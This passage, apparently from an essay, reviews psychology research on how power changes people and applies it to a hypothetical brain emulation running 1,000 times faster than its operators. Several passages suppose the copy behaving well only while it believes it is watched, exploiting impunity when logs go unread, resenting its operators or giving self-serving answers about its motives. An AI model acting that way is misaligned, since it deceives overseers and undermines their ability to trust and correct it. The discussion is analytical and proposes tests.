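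If feeling capable and feeling independent were parts of one state of mind, people high in one should be high in the other. Among 275 undergraduates, the correlation between them was 0.01. In other samples it was as high as 0.39, and across ten samples with 2,430 people it was 0.17, which is still weak. Kim and May pool their samples to address this variation. But each sample had more than 200 people, and chance alone would not easily produce such a wide range, so the link may be stronger in some groups than in others.

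In another study, 247 people recalled one situation in which they had high or low personal power and another in which they had high or low social power. Each memory changed how much of that kind of power they felt, but had no significant effect on the other kind. So making people feel independent does not necessarily make them feel they have power over others.

Kim and May then tested whether feelings of personal and social power predict different behaviour. They asked 202 people to imagine choosing software for a photo album and finding an online forum about it. Participants rated how likely they would be to consult other customers' reviews, and how useful and relevant the reviews would be. Those who felt more personal power were more inclined to use the reviews (a coefficient of 0.13), while those who felt more social power were less inclined to (−0.12).

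Kim and May had predicted this, reasoning that people used to commanding others come to overrate their own knowledge, while people who feel free can listen to advice without feeling that they have to take it. But both effects are small, and the researchers measured people's feelings of power without changing them, so something else about these people could explain the difference. The participants also didn't actually choose any software. Reading reviews is an easy way to take advice because you don't have to admit to anyone that you need help.

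Earlier research by Tost and two colleagues found that feeling powerful leads people to discount advice. Kim and May point out that those participants were estimating strangers' weights and saw another person's estimates without asking for them. Someone might seek advice when choosing software and still resent being corrected.

In a third study, 246 people imagined arriving for a birthday dinner and not getting the sea-view table they had requested. People with more social power were somewhat more dissatisfied, though this result was only just significant. Neither personal power nor the older Personal Sense of Power scale predicted people's reactions.

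The correlations with other traits are the most relevant results for a very capable mind. Self-efficacy, or confidence in achieving one's goals, correlated at 0.52 with personal power but only 0.14 with social power. Self-reported self-control was slightly higher among people with more personal power and slightly lower among those with more social power.

So if its speed made the copy feel capable and free, the closest human comparison might be a confident person who keeps her temper and finds out what other people think. That would be a change if the volunteer had been timid, but quite unlike the disinhibition and inattention people worry about in bosses. Ability might therefore change a mind without producing the usual effects of power.

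### Responsibility and assertiveness

Even the feeling of power over others can affect people in different ways. Tost distinguishes the conscious sense of power from an unconscious network of associations with the idea of power. She proposes that people who feel powerful also feel responsible, so they respond more to others' views and needs. She also proposes that becoming aware of their power activates an association between power and assertive action, so they act more assertively.

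For example, a new head teacher might feel responsible when a parent rings about a bullied child. An hour later, she might sit down at the head of the table in a staff meeting and start giving orders.

Tost suspects that the usual experimental methods have hidden the link with responsibility. This is plausible, because a student sitting alone in a room after writing an essay about power has nobody to look after.

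Tost's theory is mainly about people who hold power, but she allows that others can feel responsible too. Ability can make people feel responsible. A doctor on a plane may feel obliged to help a passenger who collapses, despite having no authority over the other passengers. A copy that noticed a fault its operators had missed might also feel it should warn them.

The copy would also have the volunteer's associations with power. If the volunteer had learned from bad bosses that powerful people interrupt and give orders, a copy that came to think of itself as powerful might start interrupting. A copy of a volunteer with different associations might become more considerate instead.

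### Power as the ability to meet one's own needs

Pratto (2015), in *On power and empowerment*, argues that psychologists should not define power in terms of relationships. She calls people empowered if they can fulfil their goals, which depends both on what they can do and on what their surroundings allow. A skilled stonemason, for example, cannot build a wall without stones. Pratto treats survival as the most basic goal, so for her power is fundamentally about meeting survival needs.

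Pratto shows the problem with defining power by relationships by asking whether she has more power than Montezuma, the Aztec emperor. He could hire an army, but she can fly in an aeroplane. That definition gives no way to compare them, because they have no relationship. Pratto instead asks how well each of them could meet their own goals.

Pratto judges people against their own goals and not against each other, so being 1,000 times faster than its operators would not in itself count as power for the copy. A copy without subordinates might still count as powerful if it mainly wants to finish a mathematical proof, because it needs little except time and has plenty of that. But if it mainly wants to hug the volunteer's children, it lacks what it needs, like the mason without stones, however fast it thinks.

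The copy might not need independence either. Pratto points out that infants and very ill people can't do without their carers, yet a committed carer puts the dependent person's goals first. A company that reliably kept the copy running and gave it what it needed would empower it in this sense while leaving it completely dependent. However, Pratto is explaining what power is, not how it changes people, and someone who can meet all their needs may simply be content.

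These distinctions also help with arguments about emulated minds. One such argument describes an uploaded human as "both very powerful (through fast, self-modified cognition) and also disconnected from humanity". This combines several claims:

- **The mind thinks fast and modifies itself.** The copy only does the first, so any change that came from self-modification would not be an effect of speed.
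- **It is very powerful.** This concerns what the mind could do in the world. It could be true of a mind that felt helpless, and false of one that felt like an emperor.
- **It is disconnected from humanity.** A mind could lose touch with people because they seem so slow, without feeling powerful at all. It might then pay them less attention, which would look like a power effect but have a different cause.

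Being disconnected from people is also different from being independent of them. The copy might rarely talk to its operators and still need them to keep it running.

### Memories of controlling other people

Much of the evidence that a feeling is enough comes from people who recalled having power over someone else. Suppose a student remembers running a summer camp and then moves an annoying fan. She might not have moved it if she had never been in charge of anybody.

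A defender of the view could reply that a memory can only have an effect through the feeling it brings back, so anything else that produces that feeling should have the same effect. But ability may produce a different feeling. Kim and May's participants could feel freer without feeling more in command, and feeling capable may differ from both, since a person can be free without being capable, or capable while under someone else's orders.

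Researchers could test this by changing the instructions. One group would recall a time when they were far better at something than everyone around them but controlled no one. A second would recall controlling people at least as able as themselves, and a third would recall buying groceries. If the first group moved the fan more often than the third, ability would seem to have an effect without control. The researchers would still need to check whether the first group was really remembering being admired, because being the best at something often brings respect.

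The copy would be a poor subject for this experiment if the volunteer had ever been a manager. It would have the volunteer's memories of being in charge, and recalling them could make it feel powerful whether it ran fast or slow.

### A fast mind that other people can pause

The copy may also lack the independence that this view requires. However fast it runs, an operator can pause it mid-sentence, so if it answered Kim and May's questions honestly, it could hardly agree that others have little say in what it does.

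Leach and colleagues found that people who remembered being under someone else's control felt less influential as well as less free. If the copy felt controlled in the same way, it might feel powerless even though it could solve problems that its operators could not follow.

But speed might affect how controlled the copy feels. If the operators leave at five on Friday and return at nine on Monday, the copy experiences more than seven years without them. Few people go that long without an instruction. The copy might stop thinking about the operators for years at a time. Pausing it wouldn't remind it of them either, because it experiences no time while paused and would notice only that the outside clock had jumped. However, it might also spend those seven years worrying about what will happen on Monday.

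The company could separate the effects of speed from those of fearing interruption by running two copies of the same volunteer, one at ordinary speed and one 1,000 times faster. It would promise both that nobody would pause them, and give neither control over anything the operators wanted. If only the fast copy became bolder or less attentive to other people, control over others could not explain the difference. To compare the copies after equal amounts of subjective time, the company would need to run the slow one for about 2.7 years for each day it ran the fast one.

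## The view that people evolved to respond to signs of rank

A promotion could in principle leave a person's character unchanged, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence, argued in a 2008 blog post that power often changes people because of how humans evolved. He discussed the consequences a day later in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*.

### Why a sincere reformer might change

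Yudkowsky begins by arguing that a tribal chief who used his position to take several wives and give his own children extra meat would, other things being equal, have left more descendants than one who shared fairly. If his children inherited some of that tendency, it would have spread.

But a man who announced such plans would never have become chief, and people don't lie well enough to hide them reliably. Someone who honestly believed that the old chief was corrupt and that the tribe would do better under new leadership had nothing to hide. So selection could have favoured people who sincerely want reform and start to abuse their position only after they win.

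The reformer isn't secretly planning any of this. Yudkowsky stresses that people act on inherited dispositions without aiming for the result that made them spread, just as someone eating a doughnut isn't trying to store fat for a famine. Once in charge, the reformer enjoys power, wants to keep it, and feels that he deserves a second wife after so much hard work.

If that is right, good intentions don't protect people from being changed by power, and neither does examining their motives afterwards. Yudkowsky compares people to programs running on corrupted hardware. Taking power looks to them like the right thing to do, so he recommends a flat rule against cheating to get it, even for the good of the tribe. The company therefore couldn't learn much by asking the copy whether its speed had changed it the way power changes people, because a copy that wanted its operators to leave the decisions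 to it might truthfully answer that it was only trying to help.

Yudkowsky did not expect a well-designed AI to have this weakness, because he thought it came from particular circuits that evolved in human brains. A copied brain would have the same circuits if the copying preserved them.

### A surge of pleasure at unchecked power

Yudkowsky supports the argument with an incident from his own life. A reporter had written a hostile article about him, and he was writing about how that felt. It occurred to him that he could publish his account as journalism, tell only his side and make the reporter look bad, and that nobody would challenge him. He wasn't planning to do this, but the thought alone gave him a rush of pleasure, which he compares to the high of making a discovery. He sat still and resisted the feeling, which passed after a few minutes.

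His skill as a writer probably did not cause the rush by itself, because he had that skill before the thought occurred to him. Only the idea that he could hurt someone and get away with it was new. The reporter presumably valued a good reputation, so the thought also involved imagined control over another person, not ability alone.

But the thought also offered revenge, as a reader pointed out in *Power Corrupts*, the comment thread on the original post. Yudkowsky may instead have felt relief, since he had just been writing about being helpless. A better test would be to imagine the same unchecked power over a reporter who had never harmed him. He also had a theory that predicted the feeling before he felt it, and he immediately recognised the feeling as an example of that theory.

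The economist Robin Hanson commented that people who know about a temptation like to collect stories of resisting it, and that leaders who later abused their power may have had dozens of such stories. The copy's good behaviour in its first week would therefore be weak evidence of how it would behave in the second.

The copy could have a moment like Yudkowsky's without controlling anybody. For example, it might notice that no operator has opened its logs for a week, which is about 19 years of its own time. Being unsupervised for that long might affect it more than its speed does.

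### Rulers who don't fit, and simpler explanations

Other commenters doubted that the theory describes real rulers. One argued that Hitler and Stalin had almost total power but used it to get more power and hurt their enemies, not to live in luxury. Their lives are a poor match for a disposition that evolved because it produced more children. The commenter also suggested that evolution had no chance to prepare anyone for ruling millions of people. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, because rulers with and without harems would then both fit it.

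Power may also go to people who were already ruthless. Yudkowsky accepted that this happens. The two explanations are compatible, but they predict different things for the copy. If power mostly goes to ruthless people and doesn't change them, a copy of a decent volunteer should remain decent at any speed.

Another commenter, Shulman, objected that Yudkowsky treats people as too similar. Shulman said that generosity in economic games is partly heritable, and that Silicon Valley gives power to different people than elections do. Yudkowsky replied that he had never called the temptation invincible. He had praised George Washington for refusing a crown.

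A further objection is that an intelligent being would want power even without a special instinct for it, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more power. Enjoying power over other people for its own sake does need an evolutionary explanation. The commenter who drew this distinction thought that even petty officials who act capriciously might not have an instinct to enjoy power. They may be bored, lazy or copying their colleagues, or they may enjoy testing what they can get away with, as crows do. A bored copy might likewise give its operators pointless tasks just to see them react.

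Another comment explains corruption without assuming that people inherit a taste for power. It describes morality as a way to settle conflicts between people of roughly equal strength, who have to compromise because neither side can win outright. Someone much stronger has less need to compromise. This explanation would apply to any mind, including the designed AI that Yudkowsky thought would be safe. If it is right, the copy would behave worse only as far as it could get away with it, whether or not it enjoyed doing so.

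### Equality among foragers

Yudkowsky himself raised an objection he considered much more important. He had thought of the argument before learning that hunter-gatherer bands are usually more equal than farming tribes and much less likely to have a chief. If most human ancestors never lived under a chief, few of them had the chance to exploit a chief's position.

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who worked on forager equality for almost two decades, accepts in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999) that before about 12,000 years ago people lived without social classes or strong central leaders. He thinks they still wanted rank, and stayed equal only because the weaker members of a band kept joining forces to keep down anybody who tried to dominate them.

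Foragers restrain would-be bosses in many ways. *Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders* lists criticism, ridicule, disobedience, desertion, removal and assassination. In *Interactions of Culture and Natural Selection in the Upper Paleolithic*, Boehm argues that foragers are just as inclined towards hierarchy as people in chiefdoms and states, and that they look equal only because those who would otherwise be subordinates are firmly in control.

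Boehm argues for an inherited inclination by comparing species. Chimpanzees, gorillas, bonobos and humans all compete for rank, and all form coalitions that can work against those above them. The simplest explanation is that their common ancestor, about seven million years ago, did both. Weapons later made rebellion safer for humans, because a weaker man with a spear could kill a stronger one from a distance. Boehm infers this from living apes and recent foragers, because the politics of early bands left little direct evidence.

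If Boehm is right, forager equality is a bigger problem for Yudkowsky's story about the reformer than for his central claim. The story requires a chief to overthrow, and forager bands had none. But the desire for rank could be millions of years older than those bands, and it must have survived in them, since some people still had to be restrained.

Killing or expelling bullies should also have affected evolution, because the men who were killed could have no more children. Henderson's *Reverse Dominance Hierarchies* describes Richard Wrangham's hypothesis that such killings gradually made humans less inclined to bully. It also quotes Nicholas Christakis, who puts the main period of monogamy at roughly 300,000 to 10,000 years ago. Those dates leave much less time for chiefs with many wives to have more children than everyone else.

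The most plausible version of the theory is narrower than Yudkowsky's. In a band that punished bullies, people would have done best by exploiting an advantage only when nobody could punish them for it. Impunity would then matter more than high rank. The copy's operators can switch it off, so this version predicts that the copy will show restraint as long as it believes they are watching and would use that power.

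Boehm also thinks people inherited a strong dislike of being dominated. The copy would have this dislike too, and its situation gives it far more reason to feel dominated than dominant. It might resent its operators without feeling superior to them.

### Two routes to rank

Even in fairly equal societies, some people have more influence than others. In *The evolution of prestige* (2001), Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White attribute part of this to how people learn. Copying a skilled hunter is easier than working everything out by trial and error, so learners do better if they can pick out the best hunter and stay close. When several learners want the same teacher, they compete by offering praise, favours and deference. The hunter gains rank, which Henrich and Gil-White call prestige, without threatening anybody.

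Dominance is rank that comes from being feared. *Two Ways to the Top* (Cheng, Tracy and colleagues, 2013) illustrates it with Henry Ford II, who ran the Ford Motor Company and humiliated employees at will. When one of them contradicted him, he would say, "My name is on the building." The paper's example of prestige is the investor Warren Buffett. Business leaders travel to Nebraska to consult him. But Buffett also runs a very large company, so his mild manners can't be due to a lack of control over others.

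Cheng and colleagues tested whether both routes work within the same group. They put 191 students into 36 same-sex groups of four to six strangers. Each student privately ranked 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the moon, and then the group spent 20 minutes agreeing on a joint ranking. Every member of a group that scored well would get $5. Afterwards the students rated one another on questions such as how much they feared or admired each person.

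The researchers also measured influence by comparing each student's private ranking with the group's final one. For each of the 15 items, they took the difference between the two positions, and they added up these differences. A smaller total counted as more influence.

| Correlation with | Dominance | Prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Influence as rated by the group | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Influence on the final ranking | 0.17 | 0.17 |
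| How much the group liked the person | −0.06 | 0.73 |

Students whom others feared (dominance) and students whom others admired (prestige) both seemed influential, but only the admired ones were popular. Dominance and prestige were almost uncorrelated (0.01).

The link with actual decisions is much weaker than the link with reputation, and the measure is flawed because a student whose private ranking was conventional would end up close to the group's answer even without speaking. The average dominance rating was also only 2.34 on a scale from 1 to 7, so there was little real fear in the group.

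In a second study, 59 other students wore eye trackers while watching six 20-second clips of three people from one of the groups. For each extra point of dominance they saw in someone, they looked at that person for 2.1 seconds longer over the two minutes. An extra point of prestige added 1.9 seconds. Both figures are adjusted for how much each person spoke and where they sat.

### How prestige might change the people who have it

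People grant prestige to those with superior skill, so a copy that solves every problem within hours may well become prestigious. If prestige changed people as dominance does, exceptional ability could produce the effects of power without any threat or punishment.

Cheng and colleagues cite earlier findings that dominant people tend to be aggressive, narcissistic and manipulative, while prestigious people tend to be agreeable and conscientious. According to *Dominance and Prestige*, a review of this research, prestigious people also monitor social situations more closely and worry more about what others think of them. This watchfulness and worry is nearly the opposite of the disinhibition and inattention that researchers associate with power.

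These are correlations, so they don't show that prestige made anyone kinder. Kind people may find it easier to win admiration. Cheng and colleagues didn't assign anyone to be feared or admired, and they measured how rank affected the group, not the person who had it.

One result in *Two ways to the top* (2013), Cheng's doctoral dissertation, comes closer to showing how people behave as rank develops. Dominant students lowered the pitch of their voices during the first minutes of the discussion, while prestige had no consistent link with changes in pitch. This result may still show how people gain dominance rather than how dominance affects them.

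There is still good reason to expect prestige to restrain people, because admirers can leave. A prestigious person who becomes rude may soon have no admirers left, whereas a feared person can keep their rank even when disliked. In some mathematical models of prestige, natural selection can also favour genes that make admired leaders more generous, but only in fairly small groups.

However, the copy's admirers may not be free to leave. If the operators depend on its work, they have to keep asking it for help even if it starts insulting them. The copy would then have something closer to control, and keeping its prestige would no longer be much of a reason to be pleasant.

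### Which signs a fast copy would notice

No ancestor met anyone who thought 1,000 times faster than other people, so evolution can't have made speed itself a sign of rank. On this view, speed should change the copy only through signs the human brain already recognises: other people's deference or fear, or a chance to act without consequences. Two copies that run equally fast could therefore turn out differently. A copy whose operators ask for its advice and thank it might become gracious and rather anxious about its reputation. Another copy of the same volunteer might become overbearing if its operators were visibly afraid of it.

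Speed would also make some of these signs hard to recognise. A frightened look that lasts half a second would seem to the copy to last about eight minutes. A man's voice vibrates roughly 100 times a second, but the copy would experience one vibration every ten seconds, which is too slow to hear. Unless the company sped up recordings to match the copy's pace, the copy would learn about deference mainly from written messages, which may affect an inherited disposition much less than a lowered head or a trembling voice.

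Supervision does not necessarily indicate high rank, though it might look like a sign of it when operators watch the copy all day. The eye-tracking study found that people watch those they fear and those they admire, but people also watch prisoners and toddlers, who don't seem to infer from this that they have high rank.

The effects of impunity are also less predictable than Yudkowsky's story suggests. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, which normally leaves both with nothing. Researchers found that offers fell as the second person's power decreased, but rose when that person had no power at all, because proposers began to feel responsible. A copy that realised its operators were helpless might similarly become protective of them.

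### What would count against this view

Researchers could test part of the view on people by placing each participant in a group of actors who control nothing the participant wants and whom the participant can't reward or punish. In some groups the actors would ask for the participant's advice and follow it. In others they would give way nervously, and in the rest they would treat the participant as an equal. Afterwards the researchers would measure disinhibition and attention to others, perhaps by offering a plate of cookies.

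If neither deference nor fear affected the participant, that would count against the view. If both had the same effect, the distinction between dominance and prestige would matter less than Cheng and colleagues suppose. It would also count against the view if people changed after discovering they had a great ability nobody else knew about, because there would have been no sign of rank to respond to.

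The company could run a similar test on two copies of the same volunteer running at the same speed. Both would get the same tasks and supervision, but one would receive deferential messages and the other plain ones. If both became equally domineering, deference would not explain the change.

Such tests could not show that the response evolved, because a person who grew up watching adults defer to a bullying headmaster might have learned to associate deference with getting away with things. Finding the same response in very different societies would make learning a less likely explanation, though children in most societies see adults defer to someone. Whether the response is evolved or learned makes little practical difference for the copy, because it would have the volunteer's memories as well as instincts.

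Researchers would have to list the signs of rank before running the copy, just as they would have to list the resources in the control view. Otherwise, if the copy changed despite plain messages and close supervision, a defender of the rank view could say that it interpreted the operators' slowness as hesitation, and their hesitation as fear.

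## How reliable the experiments on power are

Many of the findings behind the three views come from experiments on a few dozen students. Some well-known results shrank to almost nothing when other researchers repeated the experiments with more people, so it matters which findings a prediction about a fast emulated mind relies on.

### Small samples and selective publication

In 2012, Burgmer and Englich reported that people played golf and darts better after recalling a time when they had power. In the golf experiment, these people sank 3.28 putts on average, compared with 2.28 in the control group.

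Psychologists often express such a difference as d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary within a group. The standard deviation here was about 1.4 putts, so a gap of one putt gave a d of 0.71. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who recalled power putted better than about 76% of the control group. The darts result was about as large (d = 0.73).

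Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, repeated the golf experiment twice, with 73 and 70 participants. They also ran two online versions in which people traced drawings with a cursor that left an inverted trail. Across all four experiments, with 603 people, d was 0.09. That puts the average person who recalled power ahead of about 54% of the control group, where 50% would mean no effect. Adding the 82 people from the original experiments raised d to 0.19, so a small benefit is still possible.

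The recall task may not have made people feel powerful. In the first golf replication, people who recalled having power rated how much in charge they had felt at 3.53 out of 5, while the control group, who described an ordinary encounter from the day before, gave 3.27. Even when Cusack and colleagues compared only people who had felt in charge with control participants who had not, the groups differed by 0.4 putts. That comparison included just 40 people, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

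Published small experiments tend to exaggerate effects if journals mainly publish significant results. With 21 people in each of two groups, a difference has to reach a d of about 0.62 to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.1, an experiment of that size would have to overestimate it about sixfold to get a significant result.

Other areas of psychology have this problem too. In *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science*, the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. Of the original studies, 97% had significant results, compared with 36% of the replications. The effects in the replications were half as large on average.

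Research on perspective-taking shows a similar drop. In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), Galinsky and three colleagues asked people to draw an E on their own forehead. Those who had been led to feel powerful were more likely to draw it as they would read it themselves, so that it looked backwards to anyone facing them. In another experiment, 42 students read about someone who had a bad meal at a restaurant a friend had recommended, then emailed the friend that it was marvelous. The friend had no way of knowing that this was sarcastic. Students who had recalled having power were more likely than those who had recalled lacking it to think the friend would notice the sarcasm (d = 0.77).

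Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016), in *Many Labs 3*, repeated the email experiment with 2,969 people, most of them students at 20 institutions in the United States and Canada. They found almost no effect (d = 0.03), and the data rule out an effect much above 0.10. They had consulted the original researchers on the design, so a careless replication is a less likely explanation for the result.

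The evidence on the forehead experiment is less clear. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1* (Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk, 2017), a conference poster, reports an in-person replication and online versions run in the United States and Britain. Only the American online sample leaned in the predicted direction. The overall odds ratio was 0.85, with a plausible range of 0.55 to 1.33, where 1 would mean that power made no difference. The results are therefore compatible with either a fairly large effect or none.

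Lammers and colleagues defend the recall method with experiments showing that its effects depend on how easily people can remember an incident. They suggest that some replications fail because the participants find remembering one harder. That may be true, but a method that works only on people who can easily remember such an incident is a poor guide to power in general.

Power posing, in which people stand or sit in an expansive posture to feel powerful, has replicated even less well. FORRT's *Power Posing*, a record of attempts to repeat the original study, lists two failures and one mixed result. In one of the failures, *Embodying Power* (2016), Garrison and colleagues had 305 people adopt expansive or contracted poses. The expansive pose had no effect on a gambling decision, and it made people feel less powerful.

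### Guessing what the experimenter wants

Participants may also act as they think the experimenter expects, which psychologists call a demand effect. In *Interpersonal Power*, Sturm and Antonakis argue that recall experiments are prone to this. Someone who has just written about controlling another person can probably tell that the study is about power. If the next task offers a chance to be selfish, they may do what a powerful person stereotypically would. Someone who wrote about what they did yesterday doesn't get this hint. Asking people to play a boss or an employee causes the same problem.

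Recruiting more people wouldn't remove a demand effect, which could persist through any number of replications, because the same instructions would give everyone the same hint about the study's purpose. Sturm and Antonakis expect the effect to matter most when the task is obviously related to power, and less on purely cognitive tasks. Guessing a study's purpose also seems unlikely to improve participants' golf putting.

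Researchers usually check whether the recall task worked by asking people how powerful they feel. Sturm and Antonakis point out that asking before the main task gives participants another hint, while asking afterwards lets them give whatever answer seems to fit. They suggest testing the instructions on a separate group. They also prefer subtler methods, such as seating someone in a high-status person's chair or hiding words about power in a puzzle.

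Subtle methods may not make people feel powerful, though. In *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* (2023), Imada, Hopthrow and Zibell ran three experiments to test whether people who feel powerful care less about their reputation. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient analysis later. Neither recall in the first experiment nor words about power in the second significantly changed how powerful people felt. Revised recall instructions did change it in the third, which made that experiment the only real test of the three, but concern about reputation still didn't change.

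Some researchers still use the older methods. In *The impact of power on implicit attitudes toward violence*, Guo and Yun (2026) had 146 students write about controlling someone or about being controlled. The students then rated how powerful they felt and how sensitive they felt to others' emotions, and finally did a timed sorting task that measures how readily people associate violence with bad things.

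| Measure | Recalled having power | Recalled lacking power | Size of difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt power, out of 7 | 4.26 | 3.62 | 0.55 |
| Empathy, out of 7 | 4.14 | 5.33 | 1.45 |
| Association of violence with bad things | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.21 |

The effects on empathy and violence are much larger than the effect on felt power that supposedly caused them. Even if empathy depended entirely on felt power, a difference of 0.55 in felt power should produce a difference of only about 0.55 in empathy. Most of the difference in empathy must therefore have come from something else.

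Demand effects could explain the difference in empathy, since the students rated their own sensitivity soon after describing how they controlled somebody. The memories themselves could also explain it, because a student who has just written about depending on a strict landlord has been thinking about another person's moods. As in most experiments on power, there was no neutral group, so either memory could have shifted empathy. Both groups still strongly associated violence with bad things, so the results don't suggest that a memory of power makes people approve of violence.

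The company would have a similar problem testing the copy, which would have hours to work out a task's purpose while an operator introduced the task.

### People who seek power

Studies of real leaders largely avoid demand effects, but Sturm and Antonakis stress that corrupt people may be the ones who seek power. Kim and Guinote (2021) found in *Cheating at the Top* that a dominant personality explained dishonesty more consistently than power did. If dominant people are both more dishonest and more likely to become bosses, bosses will be more dishonest on average even if promotion doesn't change anyone.

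Assigning power at random solves this problem, but it also means most experiments measure how power affects students who didn't ask for it. If power affects ambitious people more strongly, these experiments will underestimate its effects on the people who usually get it.

Comparing two copies of the same volunteer would also avoid the problem, but the company would learn only about that volunteer. Someone who wants to be copied and run at 1,000 times human speed may be unusual.

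### Giving people control over real money

Sturm and Antonakis recommend experiments in which randomly chosen people control real money. Many are based on the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide a sum and the other has to accept the division. The person dividing the money actually has control over somebody, unlike someone recalling a summer job.

*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) used a version of this game in which selfish choices were also wasteful. For every 5 units a leader gained by choosing a more selfish payout, the followers together lost 6. The researchers gave some leaders more followers and some a wider choice of payouts, and counted both as more power.

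Bendahan and colleagues describe the temptation with a simple model. Let x be how selfish the leader's choice is, and n the most that people consider acceptable. Beyond n, the leader feels bad about breaking the norm:

benefit to the leader = L + l × x − c(p) × (x − n)

L is the money the leader starts with, l is the money gained from each extra unit of selfishness, and c(p) is the discomfort that each unit beyond n causes a leader with power p. Below n there is no discomfort, so the last term drops out. A leader goes beyond n only if l is larger than c(p). For example, if l is 5 and c(p) is 6, the leader stops at n, but if more power lowers c(p) to 4, the leader takes as much as possible. The model assumes that power lowers discomfort, so the experiments were needed to test whether leaders with more power really behave worse.

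In the first experiment, with 478 people, leaders made more corrupt choices when they had more followers and when they had more payouts to choose from. Weeks before the second experiment, the researchers asked its 240 participants what a fair division would be. According to Government Executive (2014), the vast majority agreed that $100 for the leader and $70 for a follower was fair, so taking $150 and leaving $10 broke a norm they had endorsed. The researchers reminded leaders of this during the game, but only about half of the leaders with relatively little power kept to the norm.

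In the second experiment, leaders who had both more power and high testosterone were the most corrupt. People who scored higher on an honesty questionnaire behaved better at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. Choosing an honest volunteer might therefore not be enough to keep a copy honest if it gained control over people.

These experiments are better evidence than recall studies because the stakes were real and leaders didn't know that other leaders had more or less power. But the effect of the number of payout options may not reflect any change in the leader's mind. In a later study using the same design, leaders with three options could earn at most €13.50, while leaders with four could earn up to €18.50. Someone equally greedy in both situations would take more with four options because more was available.

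*Does power corrupt the mind?* (2019), the later study by Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, tested 177 leaders and found different effects for the two kinds of power. Leaders with more payouts to choose from behaved more selfishly. Leaders with more followers relied less on principles such as justice and the common good when reasoning about moral problems, but the evidence that this made them more selfish was only suggestive. The result for followers is more relevant to the effects of power, because having three followers instead of one doesn't give a leader a more selfish option.

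None of these experiments made leaders more capable than their followers. They support the idea that having control can change how people behave, but they don't test whether being more capable could do the same without it.

### Selfishness, dishonesty and helping

The largest body of evidence on helping comes from *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024), which combined 106 results from 48 papers, with 14,871 participants in total. In these experiments, researchers made people feel powerful and then measured helping, giving or cooperation. The average effect was not significantly different from zero, whether researchers induced the feeling with roles (−0.10), recall (−0.03) or words about power (−0.22). These effect sizes can be read like d.

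Opposite effects can average out to near zero. Power seemed to make people much more helpful when others could see what they did (0.75), and perhaps less helpful in private (−0.37, not quite significant). If so, powerful people still care what others think of them.

But the first of those figures comes from only ten results. Four of them come from two works, one published and one unpublished, that each have a first author named Yang. Both works list two experiments with the same group sizes and proportions of women, so the same experiments may have been counted twice. Zhu and colleagues also list some negative effects whose confidence intervals are entirely positive, such as −0.88 with an interval from 0.62 to 1.14. If the minus signs are wrong, the overall average would change too.

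The evidence on dishonesty is more consistent with the idea that power corrupts. *Differentiating the Effects of Power and Status on Unethical Behavior* (2023), a meta-analysis of 132 samples, found that people with more power behaved less ethically, while people with more status behaved more ethically.

However, *Elevated power promotes prosocial behavior more than elevated status* (2025) found that people in powerful roles were more willing than those in high-status roles to prevent harm or help someone when doing so would damage their own reputation. Both findings could be true. A respected doctor may be honest about expenses and still hesitate to report a popular colleague, because the doctor's status depends on what other people think.

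*Powerlessness Also Corrupts* found that having less power led people to tell more lies to make themselves look good, apparently because they felt little esteem. A copy at the bottom of the hierarchy might exaggerate its achievements for the same reason.

The strongest overall support for power effects is still *The approach-inhibition theory of power*, a meta-analysis led by Sabey that drew on 432 papers. According to the W. P. Carey School of Business, people with more power felt more pride, happiness and gratitude, and those without it felt more fear and distress. Averaging so many results removes much of the noise, but it would not remove a bias that many of the studies share, such as one caused by participants guessing what researchers want.

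The failed replications contradict this meta-analysis less than they might seem to, because they mostly concern skill and perspective-taking, while Sabey found that power influences behaviour mainly through feelings. It is more doubtful that people's thinking changes in specific ways after they spend a few minutes remembering a time they had power.

### Why wealth is a poor stand-in for power

Some psychologists have cited studies of rich people as evidence that power corrupts. Bendahan and colleagues, for example, cite a 2012 paper by Piff, Keltner and others, which reported that people of higher social class behaved less ethically. But class usually means income, education and occupation, so a rich retired dentist who controls nobody would rank above a modestly paid prison guard who controls much of what happens to the prisoners.

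The claim about class is itself also doubtful. *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class on Prosocial Behavior* (Korndörfer, Schmukle and Egloff, 2015) tested it in eight studies with large samples from several countries. Higher-class people were more likely to give to charity, and they gave a larger share of their income. They also volunteered more, and were more trusting and trustworthy in an economic game with a stranger. The size of the effect varied, but the researchers never found the negative effect that earlier psychological research had led them to expect.

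Egloff has said that the journal that had published Keltner's work rejected the paper, and that it was rejected again after the team added data from other countries. These rejections are consistent with selective publication, though journals reject papers for many reasons.

*Social class and prosociality* (2025), a newer meta-analysis, combined 1,106 results from 471 studies. It found that higher-class people were slightly more generous and cooperative, according to Kara-Yakoubian's *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis* (2025). This doesn't show that power makes people kinder, and the earlier studies didn't show that it makes them cruel. Rich people may be more generous because they have more to spare, which wouldn't apply to the copy because it owns nothing.

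### Which power effects hold up

Well supported:

- People with more power tend to feel better and act more boldly. The link is solid, though it is less certain how much of it power causes.
- People with control over real money often use it for themselves at others' expense, and do so more when they have more control. Part of this may be greater opportunity.

Uncertain:

- Power makes people more dishonest. The average result points this way, but personality may explain much of it, and powerlessness increases some kinds of lying.
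- Power makes people less helpful. The average effect is close to zero and may depend on who is watching.
- Power reduces empathy, or makes people draw the E from their own side.
- Power makes people care less about their reputation. The one experiment that successfully made people feel powerful found no effect.

Failed in larger tests:

- Recalling power greatly improves motor skill.
- Recalling power makes people forget that others don't know what they know, at least in the email experiment.
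- Expansive postures make people feel powerful and take more risks.

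## Experts and novices: superior ability without control

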